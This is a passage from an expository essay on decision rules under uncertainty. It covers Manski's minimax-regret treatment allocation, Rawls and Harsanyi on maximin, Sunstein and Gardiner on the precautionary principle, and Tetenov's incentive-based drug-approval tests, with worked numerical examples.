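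|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

After one year, 90% of the first patients on the innovation are still alive. The group's average survival would be 0.9 years if the survivors all died immediately afterwards, and 4.5 years if they all lived another four years. Only 80% of patients on the status quo survive their first year, yet the share of patients given the innovation under minimax regret falls slightly. This is because the planner assumes nothing about later years, and the early deaths have lowered the best possible average. After four years, the lowest possible average is 3.48 years, just below the status quo's 3.5. Maximin would still give the innovation to nobody, while minimax regret gives it to 98% of patients.

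Actual trials often avoid this wait by measuring something quicker, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Manski objects that doctors then have to guess how the quick measure relates to the outcome patients care about, and a larger trial would not remove that uncertainty.

The adaptive rule can take years to drop a poor treatment when its benefits are slow to appear. In Manski's second example, a treatment for a chronic disease costs $5,000 and its benefits take twenty years to observe. If society values a year of healthy life at $10,000, the treatment isn't worth its price. The planner still gives it to more than half of patients in each of the first sixteen years, and stops only in year 18.

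Manski also points out that doing the best for each cohort separately may not minimize the largest regret over all cohorts. In a large population, even a small share of patients provides plenty of data. For a rare disease, it might be better to treat more people now for the sake of later patients, but under the adaptive rule no cohort makes that sacrifice.

### Voting and bargaining

Public decisions usually involve more than one planner. *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (Manski, 2013) illustrates with an example that majority voting doesn't necessarily favour the status quo. Suppose 45% of voters want everyone on the status quo, 40% want everyone on the innovation, and 15% want a split, say with two thirds on the innovation. Suppose also that voters like a proposal less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The split then beats the status quo by 55 to 45 and full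 adoption by 60 to 40. Cautious voters, including any who follow maximin, can't prevent learning unless they are a majority.

When both sides must agree to any change, Manski proposes that each announce the share of people it wants to receive the innovation, and that the smaller share take effect. Neither side then gains by misstating its preference. If one wants 30% and the other 40%, the result is 30%. The second side could change this only by announcing less than 30%, which would make the result worse for it. But if either side follows maximin and announces zero, nobody receives the innovation and neither side learns anything. Using the larger share instead also gives neither side a reason to misstate its preference, and learning then stops only if both sides announce zero.

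Manski applies this to a dispute in New York. In 2008, the city began measuring about 2,500 teachers, roughly 10% of the total, by their students' progress on standardized tests. The teachers' union said that any change to formal evaluation needed its consent. The rule that picks the smaller share would have let the union accept a limited experiment or keep the old system, and would have kept the old system if the union was certain that it was better.

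Groups may also experiment too little for reasons unrelated to worst cases. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) analyses voters who find out during an experiment whether they personally benefit from a reform. A voter who has the deciding vote today may lose it once others learn whether they benefit, so she has a reason to oppose the experiment. *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules* (Anesi and Bowen, 2018) studies a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative. Even a small amount of redistribution between members can achieve the best level of experimentation if no member has a veto, but more redistribution is needed if some do.

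### Objections to splitting patients

Manski often hears the objection that similar patients should get the same care, whereas splitting them between treatments gives them only the same chance of getting the innovation. Democracies accept such equal chances in jury service, random tax audits and draft lotteries, and also in clinical trials, though patients in trials usually volunteer.

Manski suggests subtracting a fixed amount from welfare whenever a planner splits the population. In the first cohort, giving everyone the innovation instead of splitting raises the largest regret from 0.133 to 0.2. The planner therefore keeps the split if she values equal treatment at less than 0.067, or about seven recoveries per hundred patients, and gives everyone the innovation if she values it more. In the second cohort, the two regrets are 0.043 and 0.05, so she gives everyone the innovation if she values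 equal treatment at more than 0.007. Concern for equal treatment doesn't lead her back to the status quo in either cohort.

She could also give everyone in a cohort the same treatment and alternate between treatments from year to year. Or different regions could adopt different policies, as American states do, although comparisons between them are reliable only if their populations respond similarly.

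Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the adaptive rule. The rule assumes that a mistake affects only the patients who receive the treatment before the planner discovers the mistake. If a drug causes damage that appears after ten years, ten cohorts will have taken it by then. Sometimes a planner can't limit a policy's effects to one group. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the example of carbon emissions. A government can impose different rules on different firms, but all their emissions affect the same climate.

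Withdrawing a product can also be difficult once patients and doctors rely on it. Manski's practical proposal for the FDA partly addresses this. A company would receive a licence to sell a limited quantity for a limited time, perhaps a year, while longer trials continued. The FDA would set a new limit as results came in, and make a full decision once it knew the outcomes that matter to patients. Sales would end when a licence expired, so the FDA would not have to decide separately to withdraw the drug.

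However, the FDA cannot decide which patients take a drug, so those who bought it under such a licence would not be a random sample. In *Welfare Implications of Learning through Solicitation versus Diversification in Health Care*, Basu considers it infeasible to assign treatments directly across a population and proposes temporarily varying people's access to them instead.

### Whether fear of the unknown slows adoption

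Manski modelled a series of cohorts who choose treatments for themselves. Each cohort sees what earlier people chose and how they fared, but not why they chose it. If people follow maximin, adoption rises gradually and levels off below the best rate. If they go by the best possible result instead, adoption starts high and quickly falls, but stays above the best rate. The data come only from people who have tried the innovation, so some people still have to go first.

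In real life, people may be slow to adopt new options because they are attached to what they already have, rather than because they reason from the worst case. In three laboratory experiments, participants who held an option with ambiguous odds preferred to keep it when offered an exchange for one with known odds. They did so with and without incentives, and whether the experimenters or the participants had determined who held which option. Someone who only disliked unknown odds would have accepted the exchange. In most choices about new treatments, the familiar option also has the better-known results, so a refusal to switch could come from attachment or from a dislike of unknown odds.

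## Where worst-case caution is reasonable

Maximin is sensible in some situations, even though in most of the examples so far it has led planners to reject promising treatments or ignore large trials. The clearest is a contest in which an opponent wants the worst case to happen.

### A real opponent

Von Neumann's theory covers *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a saboteur decides which of the two strains from the earlier example will spread, and wants as few patients as possible to recover. The status quo cures 20% of patients under strain 1 and 50% under strain 2, while the innovation cures 60% and 40%.

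As before, giving the innovation to 60% of patients guarantees the planner a recovery rate of 0.44. The saboteur can hold the average rate to 0.44 whatever she does by spreading strain 1 with probability 0.2, so she can't expect more against a competent opponent. If she gave everyone the innovation and he foresaw it, he would spread strain 2 and the recovery rate would be only 0.4.

Savage presents von Neumann's argument as advice for a player who respects the opponent's intelligence. If a careless saboteur spread each strain half the time, giving everyone the innovation would produce an average cure rate of 0.5, which is 0.06 higher than the cautious split would achieve.

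The split is safe even if the saboteur sees it, but drawing lots can depend on secrecy. Suppose the planner has to treat everyone alike, and draws lots with a 60% chance of picking the innovation. If the saboteur sees the result before he acts, the average recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. The planner would do better to choose the innovation outright, which guarantees 0.4.

In a natural epidemic, by contrast, the strain that arrives this winter doesn't depend on which drug the planner ordered. She may not know the probability of strain 2, but choosing the innovation doesn't raise it. Savage had heard people say that the minimax rule assumes a malevolent nature. He blamed this on confusing decision problems with games, which also led people to mistake regrets for payoffs.

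Rawls similarly describes his principles of justice as the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy will assign him his place. But he adds that people choosing principles should not reason from false premises. Since no such enemy exists, he needs other reasons for caution.

### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. He says that maximin is not generally a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty, but he gives three conditions, borrowed from the economist William Fellner, that make it plausible.

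One condition for worst-case caution is that the chooser has no reliable probabilities. People behind the veil of ignorance meet this condition, since they know neither their own place nor what kind of society they live in. Long records of accidents provide reliable probabilities for someone deciding whether to take a scheduled flight, so the condition isn't met there. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that regulators usually know something about the probabilities. They can often say, for example, that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, and could then use one of the less cautious rules that work with a set of probabilities.

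However, a lack of probabilities is not enough to justify maximin. The person forecasting a coin toss had no prior for the coin's bias, but one half was still a poor forecast after 90 heads in 100 tosses. There may also be other reasons for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

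Rawls also requires that the chooser care very little about gains above the amount that maximin guarantees. In the running example, the guarantee is the status quo's cure rate of 0.5. An innovation whose cure rate could be at most 0.51 meets this condition, but one whose cure rate could reach 0.9 does not.

Finally, the alternatives must have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. Rawls has in mind principles that might allow serious violations of liberty for the sake of greater total welfare. A treatment that might cure nobody would meet this condition if the disease were fatal, but a treatment that might cure 0.499 of patients instead of 0.5 would not.

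Rawls says the conditions work best in combination, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the innovation is worth either its lowest value, L, or its highest value, U. The status quo, worth 0.5, has the higher expected payoff if the probability of L is above (U − 0.5)/(U − L).

| Possible values of the innovation | Break-even probability of the lower value |
|---|---|
| 0.499 or 0.9 | 99.75% |
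| 0.3 or 0.9 | 67% |
| 0.3 or 0.51 | 4.8% |
| 0 or 0.51 | 2% |

When the possible gain is small and the possible loss is large, the planner needs only a rough idea of the probabilities. In the bottom row, she should keep the status quo if she thinks the innovation has more than a 2% chance of curing nobody. In the top row, she should keep it only if she is almost certain of the worse result.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

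The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin fails even as a rule for everyday choices. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but to take it she must fly there the next day, and the plane might crash.

The worst result of taking the New York job is a dull job, and the worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a crash. Maximin therefore requires her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

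The example has the same form as the choice between a status quo and an innovation. If her payoff is 0 in New York, 1 in Chicago and −10,000 if she dies, maximizing expected payoff means flying whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 10,001. If that chance is one in a million, the Chicago job has an expected payoff of about 0.99, but maximin still rejects it.

Rawls had already restricted maximin in a way that excludes this case. The traveller can estimate the risk from accident records, and she cares a great deal about the better job, so the example meets only his condition about intolerable outcomes.

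Rawls replied directly to Harsanyi in 1974, but about other examples, in which maximin applies to people. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. Rawls replied that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that scale makes no difference, since a country faces the same choice when it allocates medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients. Their exchange does not affect the flight example, where the uncertainty is about the state of the world.

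Rawls raised a similar difficulty himself. Suppose option A yields 0 in the first state and n in the second, while option B yields 1/n in the first and 1 in the second. Maximin always selects B, because 1/n is more than 0. If n is 1,000, the chooser gives up a possible gain of 999 to avoid a possible loss of 0.001. Rawls agreed that maximin becomes irrational for large enough n, but replied that such choices cannot arise in a society that also guarantees equal liberty and fair opportunity. A planner choosing between treatments cannot give this reply, because an innovation may well be worth between 0.499 and 0.9.

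Harsanyi also argues that a person who follows maximin in effect assigns the worst case a probability of one, or nearly one. This is true of someone who would follow maximin whatever the payoffs were. In the job example, if the Chicago job became more and more attractive, only a person who was certain of a crash would keep refusing it. But the claim is too strong for a single choice, because with the original payoffs, staying in New York maximizes expected payoff if the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,001.

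He also claims, more broadly, that maximin is reasonable only when it does about as well as maximizing expected utility. The break-even probabilities mostly support this, because when Rawls's conditions make maximin attractive, a very rough estimate of the probabilities would lead to the same choice. A planner who cannot make a better estimate can still use Rawls's conditions to recognize when she doesn't need one.

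### Catastrophes on both sides

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against serious threats before their probability is clear. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each result is, the extra $50 hardly seems worth the risk of being shot.

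Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, and Hopster says everyone who works on the principle agrees. Without this requirement, an imaginary disaster could rule out any option. Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already requires judging its probability. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and describes it as a collection of different practices.

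Gardiner thinks climate change meets all three conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions is manageable compared with that damage. Sunstein disagrees about the cost. He argues that if governments did everything they could to rule out the worst case, energy prices, poverty and unemployment would rise sharply.

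Part of this disagreement is about what to compare the cost of a precaution with. A precaution can be expensive and still cost little relative to the catastrophe. One that costs 1 is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 100. But Sunstein's point is a strong argument against unlimited spending, because each further reduction in emissions may cost more and achieve less.

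Sunstein also gives an example where the worst case is mild. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours the ban. If those were the only two possible results, allowing the technology would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of the good result was above 0.5%.

A more basic problem is that keeping the status quo can also lead to disaster. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both. Banning genetically modified crops, another of Gardiner's examples, removes whatever risk they carry but could deprive very poor people of cheap food.

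Suppose a country can keep its old staple crop or plant a modified one, and either might fail. Each payoff below is the share of people with enough to eat.

| Planting | Only the old crop fails | Only the new crop fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crop everywhere | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New crop everywhere | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half the land each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Every plan would feed 0.1 of the population in its worst case, so maximin doesn't help the country choose. If the new crop would still feed 0.15 of the population after failing, maximin would require planting it everywhere, even though people often associate the rule with caution about new technology. Under minimax regret, the country would divide the land equally between the two crops, which limits the largest regret to 0.4, compared with 0.8 for planting only one crop. Maximin would also lead to an equal split if the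 two crops could not fail together, since that would guarantee food for half the population.

Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with very bad but less than catastrophic hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Eliminating the risk of even one catastrophe might use up the whole budget and leave nothing for the hazards that are very likely to occur.

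In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he lists some exceptions. One is when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then recommend the same thing. In 2024 he concluded that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't involve a very large loss. A planner can often check these conditions without knowing any probabilities, but she needs to know roughly how good or bad each outcome would be.

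### When the largest regret is small

Savage's condition for using minimax regret is that its largest regret be small compared with what is at stake. This condition is easier to check because the planner can calculate that regret. Observation often makes the regret small at little expense, because an observation usually costs the same however many decisions will rely on it.

Suppose a million future patients have a disease. The status quo treatment cures half of them, and the innovation may cure up to 90%. If the planner never adopts the innovation, she could lose 400,000 recoveries. If she follows the majority result of a trial with 101 patients, her largest expected loss is about 8,400 recoveries. With 10,001 patients, it is about 850. A trial of a given size costs the same however many people later get the disease, so a larger population makes a large trial easier to justify.

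This reasoning can fail for a rare disease. If only 200 people will ever have it, a trial of 101 patients enrolls just over half of them, and any benefit from the result reaches only the remaining 99.

It also fails when more data would not settle the question. For the policy tested in two foreign countries, even perfect measurements of both effects could not bring the largest regret below about 9.4. The planner would need evidence from her own country, or a good reason to assume the countries are more alike.

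Savage suggested a similar test for groups whose members share goals but disagree about probabilities. Each member calculates how much worse each option is than the one he or she thinks best, and the group chooses the option for which the largest of these losses is smallest. If that loss is small, no member has reason to think the group is making a serious mistake.

Suppose an approval panel has two members. One is sure that the innovation has a cure rate of 0.3, and the other is sure that the rate is 0.9. The panel gives it to two thirds of patients, and each member thinks the overall cure rate will be 0.133 lower than if every patient received the treatment that member prefers. Savage called the method "flagrantly undemocratic", since adding 98 members who agree with the first would not change the result. Members could also gain by exaggerating their views. He thought these problems mattered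 less when a single researcher uses the method to plan a study that people with different reasonable opinions would accept.

Such an agreement can also be hard to keep. Once Peter and Paul have seen the sample of ballots, one of them will probably wish he could break their agreement to bet on the sample's majority.

### Applicants who know more than the regulator

So far, the planner has had to decide what to do with an innovation that simply appeared. In drug approval, a company first decides whether to propose the drug. The company may know its drug is useless and still hope that a trial will go well by chance.

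*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can use a statistical test to discourage such applications. The regulator first commits to the test. The company, which knows how good its product is, then decides whether to pay for a trial. If the product passes, the regulator approves it and the company earns a profit.

Suppose a trial costs 10 and approval is worth 200. A product with a 5% chance of passing has an expected revenue of 0.05 × 200 = 10, which only just covers the cost of the trial. If the chance is any lower, the company expects to lose money and does not apply. In general, a trial that costs c, for an approval worth B to the company, is unprofitable when

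probability of approval < c/B.

In the running example, the status quo cures half of patients, and the regulator approves an innovation if at least 59 of 100 trial patients recover.

| True cure rate | Chance of approval | Expected revenue | Does the company run the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35% | 0.7 | No |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 8.9 | No |
| 0.55 | 24% | 48 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 91% | 182 | Yes |

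Companies with inferior products never apply, so patients stay on the status quo and recover at a rate of 0.5. Better products can only raise that rate. The test therefore guarantees a recovery rate of at least 0.5, the same as never approving anything, and the rate is higher if the innovation is good enough for the company to test it.

The result is consistent with the theorem that never adopting is the maximin choice whatever data the planner sees. That theorem assumes that the trial takes place whether the innovation is good or bad, so an inferior product always has some chance of approval. In Tetenov's model, a company with an inferior product chooses not to pay for the trial, which removes that chance. His test maximizes the regulator's worst-case payoff over all the types of company she might face, after each company has responded to the test. The company is not a zero-sum opponent,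 because it wants profit. A saboteur who gained from harming patients might pay for the trial anyway.

Never approving is still a maximin choice in this model, and so is any test strict enough to deter every inferior product. Tetenov uses dominance to choose among them. If better products tend to produce better trial results, in a precise statistical sense, the only undominated maximin rule is a one-sided test that gives a product exactly as good as the status quo a c/B chance of approval. A stricter test would approve fewer good products without deterring any more inferior ones, and a more lenient test would make some inferior products profitable to test.

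The right significance level therefore depends on the trial's cost and the drug's potential profit, and the conventional 5% has no special status. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates this level for the large final trials before a drug's approval. These trials cost about $119 million on average, and he estimates that an approved drug earns an average profit of about $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. The best-selling tenth of drugs sell 5.5 times as much as the average, and for them the level is 2.7%. A single 5% test would be stricter than necessary for an average drug, but too lenient to deter a worthless product that could sell as well as the top tenth.

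Tetenov shows that a regulator with a prior about how many proposals are bad would choose a more lenient test than the maximin one, always accepting some slightly inferior products to approve good ones more often. Her best test approaches the maximin test as the share of bad proposals she expects approaches 100%. Tetenov thinks such pessimism is reasonable because anyone can come up with bad ideas, whereas good ones are scarce. Whether the pessimism is accurate is hard to check, because the test already deters many bad proposals and nobody observes them.

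The argument works best for a company that pays for its own trial and judges its product accurately. Under some further assumptions, Tetenov extends it to companies that are unsure of their product's quality, but their beliefs must still be ones the regulator would share if she knew them. The test would not deter an overconfident company. If a public agency paid for the trial, c would be zero for the company, so applying would be worthwhile with any chance of approval, and maximin would again reject everything.

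Later work examines how strict the test should be in other settings. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that the test's level should not be much stricter than the ratio of cost to reward. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models companies that choose how many patients to enrol, so the cost of a trial depends on its size.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus study trials that test several claims in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. Suppose a company can test a drug for four diseases in a single trial that costs 10, and each approved use is worth 200. If the drug is useless for all four and each test has a 5% level, the expected revenue is 4 × 0.05 × 200 = 40, so the trial is profitable. Dividing the level by four, to 1.25%, is called a Bonferroni correction, and it lowers the expected revenue to 10, the cost of the trial. If the four tests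 instead needed separate trials costing 10 each, the total cost would equal the original expected revenue of 40, and the regulator could leave the level at 5%.

In between, the less the cost of research rises with the number of tests, the more she should correct for that number. Many statisticians make such corrections to limit false findings, whatever the research cost. In this model, the corrections are needed because a company with a useless drug could otherwise expect to profit from testing many claims in the hope that one succeeds by chance.
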